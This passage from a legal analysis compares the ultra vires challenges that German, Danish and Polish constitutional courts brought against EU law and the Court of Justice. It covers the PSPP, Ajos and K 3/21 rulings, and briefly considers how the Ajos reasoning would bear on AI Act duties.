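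The Court of Justice then considered proportionality, the principle that EU action may not go further than its purpose requires. It gave the ECB broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors. It found none. Studies and the practice of other central banks suggested that such purchases could raise inflation, buying private assets had not been enough, and the programme was temporary and limited in volume. The only disadvantage the Court discussed was the risk that central banks would lose money on the bonds. On Article 123, it held that the purchase limits and the secrecy about individual purchases kept governments and investors from counting on the ECB to buy any particular bond.

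### Why the German court called *Weiss* incomprehensible

The German judges accepted the Court of Justice's choice of test and agreed that a central bank could have wide discretion if a serious proportionality review kept it in check. They objected that the review in *Weiss* left out the part that would have limited that discretion.

German courts review proportionality in three stages, asking whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. The German court found that the Court of Justice, in *Weiss*, had gone through the first two stages but left out nearly everything that belongs in the third. The purchases affected government debt, savings, pensions and house prices, and they kept alive companies that could not have survived without cheap credit. The Court of Justice had acknowledged some of these economic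 effects but treated them as legally irrelevant, which left nothing to weigh against the monetary aim.

The judges reasoned that this approach would let the ECB pursue any economic policy it liked, as long as it announced a monetary aim and used one of the instruments in its statute. The ECB would then be setting the limits of its own mandate, which the principle of conferral forbids.

They gave two further reasons. The Court of Justice looks at a measure's actual effects in almost every other field, including discrimination, free movement of goods and state aid, and it had not explained why bond purchases were different. The ECB is also independent of governments and parliaments. Voters have little influence on what it does within its mandate, so courts have to be strict about where the mandate ends.

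The Senate held, by seven votes to one, that this part of *Weiss* was "simply not comprehensible", and therefore ultra vires and not binding in Germany. It then examined the ECB's decisions itself. It found no evidence in the decisions, or in the ECB's press releases and public statements, that the bank had weighed the economic side effects against the expected benefit, so it held that the decisions were ultra vires as well.

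The judges held that they could not tell whether the PSPP was proportionate, because the ECB had not given its reasons, and they left it the chance to do so. They did not find that the programme was too large or that the ECB had no right to buy bonds. On Article 123 they followed the Court of Justice, despite "considerable concerns". They also rejected the identity claim, since the central banks did not share losses on government bonds. Introducing such sharing later could have made German taxpayers liable for other countries' debts without a vote in the Bundestag, which the court stated would violate Article 79(3).

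### How the dispute ended

The judgment required the government and the Bundestag to work towards a proportionality assessment by the ECB. After a transitional period of at most three months, the Bundesbank had to stop buying bonds under the PSPP and plan the sale of those it held, unless the ECB's Governing Council adopted a new decision showing that the programme's economic side effects were not out of proportion to its monetary aim.

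If the ECB answered one national court, it might soon have to answer others. In its statement that day, it took note of the ruling and pointed out that the Court of Justice had found that the bank was acting within its mandate (ECB, 2020).

The dispute was resolved indirectly, and the Bundesbank never stopped its purchases. In early June 2020 the ECB's Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of the purchases, and the ECB published an account of the discussion. The ECB also allowed the Bundesbank to pass documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and the Bundestag. On 2 July a large cross-party majority in the Bundestag declared that the ECB had met the court's requirements, and the finance ministry agreed.

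Bündnis Bürgerwille, the campaign group of some of the complainants, complained in *Alliance Citizens' Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) that most of the documents were secret and that not even the judges had seen them. Two sets of complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment, but it dismissed both applications on 29 April 2021, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution relating to the judgment* (2021).

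The Court found the applications to enforce the PSPP judgment inadmissible because they asked for more than an enforcement order can provide (Bonini, *Is the fundamental right to democracy at stake in Germany?*). It added that they would have failed anyway (Klamert 2021, *The Weiss/PSPP story*), because the government and the Bundestag had wide latitude in deciding how to comply and had taken action.

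The judges therefore never decided whether the ECB's reasons were good. Bündnis Bürgerwille's *What remains of the "right to democracy"?* quotes the economist Volker Wieland's remark that "only a long essay" now seemed to be enough. The group conceded that the ECB had become more willing to discuss the side effects of its policies, which it had refused to do throughout the proceedings. The judgment seems to have changed how the ECB explains its purchases, but there is no sign that it changed how many bonds the ECB bought.

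In response to the PSPP judgment, the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany on 9 June 2021 for violating the primacy of EU law. Such proceedings can reach the Court of Justice and lead to fines. The Commission closed the case on 2 December 2021, after the German government had given three assurances. The government recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice, accepted that only the Court of Justice can review the lawfulness of EU acts, and promised to use all the means at its disposal to prevent another ultra vires finding.

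The third promise is weaker than it sounds, because the government cannot tell an independent court how to decide. The Commission could not easily demand that German politicians discipline their courts while it was pressing Poland to keep politicians out of its courts.

### The arguments over the judgment

Most academic reaction was hostile. Feichtner wrote within days of the ruling that commentators were baffled by its legal reasoning, its tone and its disregard for the political consequences.

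One criticism of the judgment is that it confuses the limits of the EU's powers with their use. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, conferral governs the limits and proportionality governs the use. On this view, a disproportionate bond purchase might be annulled, but its disproportionality does not show that the member states never granted the power. The German judges reasoned that monetary and economic policy overlap so much that only an assessment of a measure's effects can separate them, and that the Court of Justice itself had made proportionality a condition of the ECB's acting within its mandate.

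The finding that *Weiss* was arbitrary is harder to defend. Feichtner thinks the German court's real grievance was that the Court of Justice had not reviewed proportionality in the German way. The judgment supports her. In it, the German court acknowledges that the Court of Justice seldom carries out the third stage, and that a search for manifest errors "may well be in line with traditional case-law" in other fields. A court that applies its usual method to a new case may get the answer wrong, but the result is hard to call arbitrary. The German judges' view that questions about the limits of EU power called for a stricter method is respectable, but under *Honeywell* they have to accept a defensible ruling from the Court of Justice even if they have good arguments against it.

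Another objection, from *Discours de la méthode* (2020), is that the German court faulted the ECB for leaving out a full weighing of side effects but did not ask whether EU law required one. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union obliges EU institutions to give reasons for their acts, but the judgment does not discuss whether EU law requires those reasons to include such a weighing.

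Feichtner quotes Kelemen, the critic of constitutional pluralism, and the law professor Federico Fabbrini, who warned in the *Washington Post* that the PSPP ruling would encourage courts in Poland and Hungary to disregard EU law. Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, welcomed it as one of the most important judgments in the EU's history. But his government was already in open conflict with the Court of Justice, so the ruling probably gave it an argument for defying that court more than a motive to do so.

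Feichtner also objected to whose interests the judges had in mind. Their list of side effects emphasized savers, and they ruled in the first months of the pandemic, when highly indebted countries depended on ECB support. She wrote that the ruling "cloaks German hegemony in the mantle of democracy".

The court's main defence is that without national review, the EU's institutions would be the only judges of their own powers. Höpner (2020), a political scientist, argues similarly. Riedl, on Verfassungsblog, calls *Weiss* a cautionary example of a ruling that ignored the programme's economic side and so made any real test of proportionality impossible.

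These arguments support keeping a power of review more strongly than they support using it against *Weiss*. The Court of Justice had answered the referred question at length and by its normal method, and a few weeks of paperwork could fix the defect in the ECB's decisions.

### The other challenges

The German court has considered ultra vires claims against several other EU measures and rejected them all. The first big case after *Honeywell* also concerned the ECB. In September 2012, during the euro crisis, the bank announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of heavily indebted member states under a plan called Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). It has never bought any under this plan. In January 2014 the German court made its first reference to the Court of Justice and made clear that it thought the plan unlawful. The Court of Justice upheld the plan, subject to conditions, in *Gauweiler*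 (2015). In June 2016 the German court accepted that result but criticised the Court of Justice for taking the ECB's stated aims on trust.

In the Banking Union case, decided on 30 July 2019, the German court reviewed EU legislation. One regulation gave the ECB the supervision of large banks, and another created a European board to wind up failing ones. The court held that neither was ultra vires if read strictly, meaning that national authorities kept all tasks the regulations did not expressly transfer. It accepted that the independence of the ECB and the board weakened democratic control, but thought that judicial review and reporting duties to parliaments made up for this.

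In 2020 the EU agreed to borrow up to €750 billion for a pandemic recovery fund, and complainants soon challenged the German law approving the arrangement in the Constitutional Court. Lucke was again among them, as AP's *German court refuses effort to block EU recovery fund* (2021) reported. The court refused an injunction in April 2021 and rejected the complaints on 6 December 2022. It held that the treaties did not clearly forbid the EU to borrow for a specific purpose, within limits of time and amount. The judges doubted that all the money had enough to do with the pandemic, but found no manifest breach. Judge Peter Müller dissented, partly because the court had not consulted the Court of Justice.

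*Egenberger* was the first major test of the Court of Justice's authority after PSPP. Vera Egenberger, a social worker who belonged to no church, applied in 2013 to work on an anti-racism project at the Diakonie, a Protestant welfare organisation, and did not get an interview (Humanistische Union's *Religionszugehörigkeit und christliche Loyalität bekommen wieder mehr Gewicht* (2025) gives her side). In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that courts must be able to check whether a job really requires church membership, and the Federal Labour Court awarded her compensation. The Diakonie asked the Constitutional Court to treat the Court of Justice's ruling as ultra vires and a violation of constitutional identity.

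On 29 September 2025 the Second Senate decided that the ruling was at least defensible, and so binding. The Diakonie still won, because the Senate found that the EU directive left Germany some room and that the labour judges had given too little weight to the church's right to run its own affairs. The more a post matters to a church's religious identity, the more weight its demand for membership carries, according to the Bundestag research service's *Der Egenberger-Beschluss des BVerfG vom 29. September 2025* (2025). The case went back to the Federal Labour Court, which scheduled a new hearing for 21 May 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Religiously Sensitive Union Law in Fundamental-Rights Pluralism* (2026). Frank Schorkopf, who co-wrote that article, represented the Diakonie.

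Legal scholars disagree about what the order means for the future. The constitutional lawyer Heiko Sauer, in Verfassungsblog's *Kurswechsel im Europaverfassungsrecht* (2025), thought the court was becoming friendlier to EU law. Riedl replied that the judges had examined the Luxembourg ruling thoroughly before accepting it, so their power of review was intact.

Wendel and Geiger praise the result but criticise the judges for consulting only German-language scholarship when deciding whether a reading of EU law was defensible. The judges also unexpectedly carried out a *Solange* test, and asked whether EU law adequately protects the particular right at stake, here religious self-government, instead of fundamental rights as a whole. EU law passed, but a complainant could find it easier to show a gap in the protection of one right than a general decline.

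| Decision | Disputed EU measure | Did the Constitutional Court refer it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Honeywell*, 2010 | Court of Justice ruling on age discrimination | No | Not ultra vires |
| OMT, 2016 | ECB plan to buy bonds of states in crisis | Yes, 2014 | Accepted, subject to the Court of Justice's conditions |
| Banking Union, 2019 | Two regulations on supervising and winding up banks | No | Not ultra vires if read strictly |
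| PSPP, 2020 | Bond purchases and the *Weiss* ruling | Yes, 2017 | Ultra vires until the ECB gave reasons |
| Recovery fund, 2022 | EU borrowing of up to €750 billion | No | No manifest breach |
| *Egenberger*, 2025 | Court of Justice ruling on church employers | No, the labour court had | Not ultra vires, but complainant won under German law |

Only one of six cases succeeded, which suggests a high threshold. The threshold for legislation seems even higher, because that case did not concern a regulation or directive, and the court has never held that the EU lacked the power to adopt one. In the Banking Union case it upheld a regulation based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the internal-market power on which the AI Act also mainly rests. The court did stop Germany from ratifying an agreement on a Unified Patent Court in 2020, but that was because too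 few members of the Bundestag had voted for it.

A reference to the Court of Justice is an early sign that the German court may refuse to follow EU law. The German court has referred questions only about OMT and the PSPP, and both times it already believed that the ECB had probably exceeded its powers. *Honeywell* requires it to give the Court of Justice a chance to rule before any refusal, so a challenge to new EU legislation should be visible well in advance. The PSPP reference came almost three years before the judgment.

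It is harder to predict how the judges will apply the word "manifest". In 2020 seven of them found a manifest breach in an EU Court of Justice ruling that followed a familiar method. In 2022 the same Senate, with some new members, had doubts about the recovery fund but let it pass. Both cases involved hundreds of billions of euros and the Bundestag's control of public money, so the subject matter does not explain the difference well. The uproar over the PSPP judgment may have made the judges more cautious. If so, a later Senate could become bolder again without changing the wording of the test.

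## What did the Danish Supreme Court refuse in Ajos?

On 6 December 2016 the Danish Supreme Court refused to follow the Court of Justice in a dispute between the company Ajos and a former employee over three months' salary. The Danish judges held that, in disputes between private parties, Danish law gives no effect to principles that the Court of Justice has developed without a specific treaty article behind them. Unlike the German judges in the PSPP case, they did not find that an EU institution had manifestly exceeded its powers.

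### Section 20 of the constitution

Denmark has no constitutional court, so its Supreme Court decides constitutional questions alongside ordinary appeals. The 1849 constitution did not provide for judicial review of statutes. The court first claimed that power in 1921, and only where a statute's conflict with the constitution was "certain and manifest" (Šadl and Mair, *Mutual Disempowerment*, 2017).

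Denmark's EU membership rests on section 20 of the constitution, which allows parliament to transfer powers to international bodies "by statute and within specified limits", in the translation attached to the Danish Supreme Court's Ajos ruling (*Judgment of the Supreme Court*, 2016). Such a statute needs either a five-sixths majority in parliament or a simple majority and a referendum. Danes approved the European patent court in such a referendum in 2014.

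Before Denmark joined, its foreign minister explained to parliament what "specified limits" meant. Parliament could not hand over all its legislative power. The statute had to set out which subjects the international body could deal with, and whether it could make general rules, take individual decisions or settle disputes. The body could not decide the extent of its own powers.

The statute is the Accession Act of 1972. It lets the EU institutions exercise powers within the limits of the treaties it lists, and it brings into force the provisions of those treaties that EU law makes directly applicable. Parliament has since added each major new treaty to the list.

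Opponents of two of those treaties took the government to court. In the Maastricht case, decided in 1998, they argued that the EU's powers had become too vague for section 20, partly because the Court of Justice kept developing the law. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge but set out when Danish courts can refuse to apply an EU act. They must first let the Court of Justice rule on the act, and they can normally rely on its answer. But if, in an "extraordinary situation", they can say "with the requisite certainty" that the act goes beyond the powers Denmark transferred, they must treat it as inapplicable in Denmark. The same applies to principles from the Court of Justice's case law.

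The Lisbon case, decided in February 2013, was mainly about which procedure Denmark should have used to approve the Lisbon Treaty, according to Krunke's *The Danish Lisbon Judgment* (2014). The government had not used section 20 because it thought the treaty transferred no new powers. The Supreme Court accepted this but added that the Danish authorities had to make sure it remained true.

### An employee without severance pay

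Ajos, a building contractor, dismissed Karsten Eigil Rasmussen in May 2009, when he was 60 and had worked there for 25 years. Under the Salaried Employees Act, an employee with that much service normally received three months' salary as severance pay. Section 2a(3) excluded employees who would receive an old-age pension from the employer and had joined the pension scheme before they turned 50. Danish courts applied this exclusion to anyone who could draw the pension, whether or not they did. Rasmussen did not draw his pension, but started a new job in June and moved his pension rights there. Ajos refused to pay him severance.

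The EU's Employment Directive of 2000 forbids age discrimination at work. In October 2010, in a case brought by Ole Andersen, the Court of Justice held that the Danish exception broke the directive when applied to people who wanted to keep working. Andersen could rely on the directive because his employer was a regional authority. Directives place duties only on states, so individuals can rely on them against public bodies but not against private employers. The Danish Supreme Court's *Severance allowance* (2020) summarises its judgments of January 2014, which applied the Andersen ruling to public employees. Private employees in the same position still got no severance allowance.

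The Court of Justice had found a way around this gap. In *Mangold*, the 2005 ruling that Honeywell later challenged in Germany, it held that the ban on age discrimination was a general principle of EU law, which the directive only spelled out. It confirmed this in *Kücükdeveci* (2010), where a German employer had ignored a worker's years of service before the age of 25 when calculating her notice period. In the Court's view, the principle itself required national courts to set aside a conflicting statute, even in a dispute between private parties.

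Rasmussen's trade union sued Ajos in 2012. He died during the case, and his estate continued it. Denmark's Maritime and Commercial Court ruled against Ajos in January 2014, and the company appealed with the help of Dansk Industri, an employers' organisation.

### The ruling from Luxembourg

In September 2014 the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether the general principle covered the Danish exception. It also suggested a compromise, asking whether a Danish court could weigh the principle against legal certainty, meaning an employer's interest in relying on a clear statute, given that the employee might be able to claim compensation from the state.

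The Danish judges' doubts had some support in Luxembourg. Advocate General Juliane Kokott had called the use of the principle against private parties "a makeshift arrangement". Another Advocate General, Verica Trstenjak, had warned that a private person could never be certain when an unwritten principle would prevail over a written law.

The Court of Justice rejected the compromise on 19 April 2016 in *Dansk Industri*. It held that the Danish court had to interpret the statute in line with the directive, changing its own case law if necessary. If that was impossible, it had to leave the exception unapplied. Neither legal certainty nor the chance of suing the state removed these obligations. The Court added that Danish judges could not call a different reading impossible merely because they had always read the provision the same way.

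That left the Supreme Court with two options, as Klinge (2016) puts it in *Dialogue or disobedience*, and it chose a third.

### Could the judges read the statute differently?

All nine judges held that they could not interpret the exception in line with the directive because that would be *contra legem*, meaning against what the statute clearly provides. EU law does not require a court to interpret a national statute *contra legem*.

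The judges pointed to parliament to answer the objection that the only obstacle was their own case law. In 1991 the Supreme Court had denied severance pay to someone whose pension came to a lump sum of about DKK 9,000 and DKK 8 a year. Parliament responded in 1996 by protecting people who joined a pension scheme late in life, but left the rest of the rule unchanged. When it implemented the directive in 2004, it assumed that the severance rules could stay as they were. The judges concluded that parliament had endorsed their reading.

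This part of the judgment is more open to doubt than the unanimous vote suggests. In the English translation, the exception applies if the employee "will" receive a pension on leaving, and Rasmussen did not receive one. According to Clasen (2022), in *Liability for late implementation of EU law following ruling from the ECJ*, the Danish Ministry of Employment at first thought the courts could reconcile the Act with EU law, so it put off changing the Act. If the Supreme Court had agreed, it could have ordered Ajos to pay without ruling on the limits of EU law.

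### Why the unwritten principle had no effect

The judges then split eight to one on whether to set the exception aside. The majority accepted that the Court of Justice decides what EU law requires, including whether a rule has direct effect between individuals. But they held that whether the rule has that effect in Denmark depends first on the Accession Act.

The Act brings treaty provisions into force, but the majority found none on which the principle was based. In *Mangold* and later cases, the Court of Justice had traced the principle to "various international instruments" and to the member states' shared constitutional traditions. Article 6(3) of the Treaty on European Union recognises general principles drawn from such sources. But when the Danish parliament approved the article's predecessor in 1993, it did not treat that article as one of the provisions that transferred powers or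 applied directly in Denmark.

The majority also considered the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose Article 21 explicitly bans age discrimination. The Charter became binding only in December 2009, half a year after the dismissal, so it could not have decided the case. The majority still held that the Accession Act had not made it directly applicable in Denmark either, relying partly on a minister's assurance to a parliamentary committee that the Charter placed no legal obligations on individuals.

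The Court of Justice had asked national courts to protect EU rights "within the limits of" their jurisdiction. The Danish Supreme Court's majority concluded that setting the exception aside would exceed its powers as a court, so Ajos did not have to pay.

The majority treated the question as one of interpreting a Danish statute, the Accession Act. It did not ask whether it had the "requisite certainty" that the 1998 judgment requires before a Danish court rejects an EU act, and it did not need to find a Court of Justice ruling incomprehensible, as the German court did. This makes a refusal easier in Denmark than in Germany. A Danish refusal may also be easier to reverse, since parliament could amend the Act to cover general principles, as long as it followed section 20.

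### The dissent

Judge Jytte Scharling applied the 1998 test and found that the situation was not extraordinary. She wrote that Danes knew how the Court of Justice worked when they joined, and had debated its case law before their referendum. The Court had also developed the principle of the primacy of EU law without a treaty article, and in 1976 it had held that a treaty article on equal pay bound private employers directly. Parliament amended the Accession Act in 2008, three years after *Mangold*, and made no reservation about the ruling.

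The majority answered that the 2008 amendment served only to approve the Lisbon Treaty, and that its preparatory documents did not mention *Mangold*. The omission shows that parliament did not discuss the ruling, but it is weak evidence that parliament meant to exclude the principle. Scharling's point about primacy is harder to answer, because Danish courts apply that unwritten principle from Luxembourg whenever they let an EU regulation override a Danish statute. The best reply is probably that Danish politicians knew about primacy in 1972 and accepted it, whereas nobody then could have foreseen a general principle that made a private employer pay money a statute said it did not owe.

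### Critics and defenders

Madsen, Olsen and Šadl (2017), in *Legal Disintegration?*, call the result "deeply troubling" from a European point of view. If each country's accession statute decides which EU rules count, every member state ends up with its own version of EU law. They also doubt that the judges were as restrained as they claimed to be. EU law is part of Danish law, so applying the statute meant breaking another part of Danish law, and choosing between the two was a political act. They offer three explanations for the ruling: a political climate that favoured national sovereignty after Brexit and the refugee crisis, the court's harder line on the EU since the Lisbon judgment, and Danish irritation with international courts that read texts expansively.

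Šadl and Mair blame both courts. They describe a Danish legal culture in which judges keep close to the text and to what parliament intended, and they think the Court of Justice showed little patience with it. The Danish court had raised a serious problem, and the Court of Justice answered by restating existing case law. They also criticise the Andersen ruling behind the case. The Court of Justice usually gives states wide discretion over retirement ages, but it applied a stricter test to the Danish severance rule, which also involved a national choice about work and old age. In their view, the clash weakened both courts as protectors of individual rights.

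The main argument for the judgment is fairness to employers. The Danish parliament's EU advisers observe that companies gain legal certainty because they can rely on Danish statutes (EU-konsulenten's *Højesteret går imod EU-Domstolen i sag om forbud mod aldersdiskrimination* (2016)). Ajos dismissed Rasmussen more than a year before the Andersen ruling, when the statute and decades of case law indicated that it owed him nothing. If Denmark failed to adapt its law, it seems fairer for the state to pay than the employer. But the majority's reasoning also protects a company that dismissed someone in 2013, when its lawyers could have read the Andersen ruling.

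The same note contrasts Denmark with Germany, where the labour courts followed *Mangold* and the Constitutional Court let it stand. Nielsen and Tvarnø (2017), in *Præjudikat eller ikke præjudikat*, warn against reading too much into the comparison. The Danish majority interpreted a clause in Danish law that specifies which provisions come into force, and the German statute approving the Maastricht Treaty has no such clause.

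### What happened afterwards

The refusal in *Ajos* mattered only for older dismissals, because parliament had already repealed the exception. Since 1 February 2015, employees dismissed after 12 years have received one month's salary, and those dismissed after 17 years have received three months' salary, whatever their pension. Workers dismissed under the old rule turned to the state for compensation.

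The Danish Supreme Court's *Claim for compensation against the Danish State was time-barred* (2020) describes a May 2019 judgment against an estate that had sued the Ministry of Employment over the same exception. The employee had left his job on 30 June 2009, and the estate sued exactly five years later, after the three-year limit had passed. The court's summary does not name the parties, but the dates match Rasmussen's. If the estate was his, it recovered nothing from the employer or the state.

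Some other workers got the money they were entitled to under EU law, but from the state and about eight years late. Clasen reports that in October 2021 the Eastern High Court ordered the ministry to compensate four private-sector employees who had lost their jobs in 2013 and 2014. The judges accepted that the law had been unclear before the Andersen ruling, but found that the ministry should have changed it by June 2013 instead of waiting for pending cases.

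### Written AI rules and judge-made duties

Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a private company in Aarhus that uses an AI system to rank job applicants will have to put a competent person in charge of overseeing it. That duty is in the text of a regulation, and the Accession Act covers the treaty article that makes regulations directly applicable. The *Ajos* reasoning therefore gives a Danish court no grounds to refuse to apply the duty. To refuse, the court would have to use the 1998 test and be sufficiently certain that the treaties gave the EU no power to adopt the rule.

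Suppose the system marks down older applicants, and a 58-year-old woman sues the company. The Danish Anti-Discrimination Act forbids employers to discriminate by age in recruitment and provides for compensation. She can win under this Act without invoking any unwritten EU principle, so *Ajos* does not block her claim.

A third applicant learns that the system marked him down because he does not own a home. The Danish Act does not list wealth among the forbidden grounds, but Article 21 of the Charter lists "property". He would have to convince the Court of Justice that the Charter applies to his case, perhaps because the AI Act regulates the system, and that the Charter's ban on property discrimination binds private employers. Even if he succeeded, a Danish court could cite *Ajos* and hold that the Accession Act has not made the Charter directly applicable in Denmark.

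Nielsen and Tvarnø think few workers will need the Charter, because Danish statutes already cover most discrimination. Their example of a gap is a case about a car loan. The Danish lender Jyske Finans demanded extra proof of identity from a Danish citizen because he was born in Bosnia, but not from his Danish-born partner. The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that this was not ethnic discrimination under the relevant directive, but the ruling leaves open whether it breaches Article 21 of the Charter. A lender's AI system could easily draw the same distinction.

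They also argue that the Supreme Court's remarks on the Charter are not binding precedent, because the case did not depend on them. This has mattered more since 2018, when the Court of Justice held in *Egenberger* and in cases about paid leave that some Charter rights do bind private employers. A Danish court that wanted to follow those rulings could treat the remarks as an aside. But eight Supreme Court judges made them deliberately, and lower courts will probably hesitate to ignore them.

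An AI rule in a directive would be more vulnerable than the AI Act to a refusal like the one in *Ajos*. If Denmark implemented the directive badly, nobody could rely on the directive itself against a private company. In many other member states, a claimant could try to fill the gap with a general principle of EU law, but in Denmark *Ajos* would probably leave only a claim against the state.

Danish courts are more tolerant when the Court of Justice interprets a written rule broadly. In its 1998 judgment, the Danish Supreme Court accepted that the Court of Justice may look beyond a provision's wording to its purpose. If the Court of Justice read demanding duties into the AI Act's articles on human oversight, a Danish court would have little reason to object, because the duties would still have a basis in the text.

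A case about the rules for frontier models would differ even more from *Ajos*. Those rules are written in the AI Act, and the Commission enforces them against the developer, so the dispute would not be between private parties.

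## What remains of the Polish tribunal's challenge to EU law?

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal did not ask the Court of Justice for its view, as the German and Danish judges had before refusing to follow it. In two rulings in 2021, it declared articles of the EU treaties themselves incompatible with the Polish constitution, insofar as the Court of Justice reads them as protecting the independence of Polish judges. The tribunal had a stake in this because some of its own members held disputed seats.

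### How the tribunal changed hands

The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the tribunal's 15 members. In October 2015, shortly before a general election, the outgoing Sejm chose five new judges, three for seats that fell vacant in November and two for seats that fell vacant in December, after the new Sejm had taken over. The Law and Justice party (PiS) won the election, and the new Sejm declared all five choices void and elected five others.

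That December, the tribunal ruled that the old Sejm had validly filled the three November seats, but not the other two. But the President of the Republic never swore in the three rightful judges and instead swore in the new Sejm's candidates, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case-Law Digest* (2026).

The three rival judges had to wait a year before they could sit. On 20 December 2016 Julia Przyłębska, then running the tribunal, admitted them and called a meeting to nominate its next president. Eight of the 14 judges present declined to vote because the fifteenth was absent. Five of the other six, who included the three new judges, voted for Przyłębska, exactly the minimum needed. The President of the Republic appointed her the next day. She presided over the larger of the two cases in 2021, and Mariusz Muszyński, one of the three judges she had admitted,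 sat on the bench with her.

### The two rulings of 2021

The smaller case, P 7/20, concerned the Supreme Court's Disciplinary Chamber, which PiS had created and which could punish judges. On 8 April 2020 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's power over disciplinary cases against judges until the Court had decided whether the rules were lawful. In a case about prosecuting a judge for a traffic offence, the same chamber asked the tribunal whether Poland had to obey such orders.

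On 14 July 2021 a five-member panel of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled, by a majority, that Poland did not have to obey the Court of Justice's interim measures on Polish courts. Article 279 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Court order "any necessary interim measures", and Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union obliges states to carry them out. The tribunal held that both articles violate the Polish constitution insofar as the Court uses them to reorganise Polish courts. In *The obligation of an EU Member State to implement interim measures* (2021), it reasoned that Poland had never given the EU power over its courts, and could not do so, because they belong to the constitutional core. The ruling left the EU measure formally in force but barred Polish authorities from applying it.

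The tribunal had never carried out an ultra vires review before, although it had kept the option open since upholding Poland's accession treaty in 2005. It openly took its test from the German PSPP judgment, including the words "manifest" and "structurally significant", but left out the safeguards. The German court had waited for a preliminary ruling and then examined that ruling's reasoning at length. The Polish judges said they would not assess the order's content, but still found that it manifestly exceeded the EU's powers. Their main complaint about the order's reasoning was that it did not explain why Poland's existing guarantees of judicial independence were inadequate.

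Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki brought the larger case, K 3/21, about Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires states to provide effective legal remedies in the fields that EU law covers. The Court of Justice reads this as a duty to have independent courts. In March 2021, and again on 6 October, the court ruled on the power of Polish judges to check whether other judges had been properly appointed.

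The Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled on 7 October 2021, with two of its 12 judges dissenting. In *Assessment of the conformity to the Polish Constitution of selected provisions* (2021), it held that Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union is unconstitutional insofar as it allows Polish courts to review the appointment of judges, bypass the constitution, or apply rules that parliament has repealed or the tribunal has struck down. It also found Article 1, which refers to "an ever closer union", unconstitutional insofar as integration reaches a stage where EU bodies exceed their powers, the constitution is no longer supreme and Poland cannot function as a sovereign democracy.

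In its finding on Article 1, the tribunal named no EU act. Taken literally, the finding forbids little, since nobody argues that the EU may exceed its powers. But the tribunal could use it later, because it left the tribunal to decide when the EU had exceeded them.

The challengers were voters in Germany and an employer in Denmark. In Poland, the head of government asked for relief from duties that his own party's laws had triggered. The Polish ruling, K 3/21, was also much broader than the German one, which concerned one bond programme, and the Danish one, which concerned a shrinking group of older dismissals. The Polish tribunal told every court in the country not to apply a treaty article as the Court of Justice interprets it.

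The tribunal's argument about conferral was also harder to make than the German and Danish courts' arguments. Those courts reasoned that their parliaments had never approved what the courts were refusing to accept. The Polish parliament had approved Articles 1 and 19, so the tribunal could object only to how the Court of Justice had interpreted them.

### What the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Poland*

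The European Commission sued Poland in July 2023. Donald Tusk's government, which took office that December, later withdrew Poland's defence and accepted every complaint. The Court of Justice still had to decide for itself whether Poland had broken EU law, and on 18 December 2025 its Grand Chamber upheld the whole action in *Commission v Poland* (C-448/23).

The Court reasoned that a state is responsible for what its courts do, including its constitutional court. It concluded that Poland had breached Article 19 because the tribunal had forbidden other Polish judges to apply it.

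On ultra vires review, it reasoned that deciding where the EU's powers end requires interpreting the treaties, and Article 267 gives the Court of Justice final authority to interpret them. The principle of conferral does not change this. On this view, a national court may decide what limits its constitution sets on joining the EU, but from the day of accession the state is bound by the treaties as the Court interprets them, with no reservations except those in its act of accession.

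The tribunal had also relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the EU to respect the national identities of its members. The Court rejected this argument for two reasons. First, the rule of law and judicial independence are among the common values in Article 2, which every member accepted when it joined, so a duty to respect them cannot harm a state's identity. Second, Article 4(2) never lets a state decide on its own to depart from EU law, whatever the subject. The second reason matters more outside Poland, because few disputes over identity are about judicial independence.

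The *Foto-Frost* rule therefore also applies to objections based on national identity. A constitutional court that thinks a regulation harms its country's identity must ask the Court of Justice whether the regulation is valid under Article 4(2). If it objects to the Court's reading of a treaty article, it can ask the Court to take national identity into account, but it must follow the answer.

Finally, the Court held that the Polish tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. A mistake in an appointment has that effect only if it is serious enough to create a real risk that politicians could influence the outcome, and so give people reasonable doubts about the judges. The Sejm's second election in 2015 met that test. So did Przyłębska's appointment, because three of the judges who took part in the vote should not have been there. The European Court of Human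 Rights had reached a similar view of one of the three in *Xero Flor* (2021).

The judgment does not say whether the tribunal's rulings are void, which Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* calls a missed chance. An earlier case suggests an answer. In 2021 a disputed chamber of the Polish Supreme Court reopened a final 2006 judgment that had banned the sale of certain crossword magazines. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a lower court must treat such a chamber's ruling as null and void where the primacy of EU law requires it (*A national court must consider the judgment of a higher court*, 2025).

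### The replies, and Karlsruhe

The tribunal rejected the judgment on the day it came out. According to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish Constitutional Court is illegitimate* (2025), it said the ruling rested on the false premise that EU law has primacy over Polish law. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional tribunal violated European law, rules EU court* (2025) reported that a former PiS prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation" that would deprive Poland of its sovereignty. The European Conservative's *The Founding Lie of EU Centralisation* argues that the Court has given itself the power to determine its own competences and has used the broad values in Article 2 to make them practically unlimited.

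The objection that the Court of Justice is judging its own case has some force. The Court bases its claim to the last word on the treaties, so its argument cannot persuade anyone who holds that the treaties apply in Poland only because the constitution allows it.

The point about accession is stronger. The Court of Justice had been asserting primacy over national constitutions for more than 30 years when Poland joined in 2004. Advocate General Dean Spielmann, who advised the Court in this case, wrote that no state can be made to join, but a state that has chosen to join must respect the "rules of the game".

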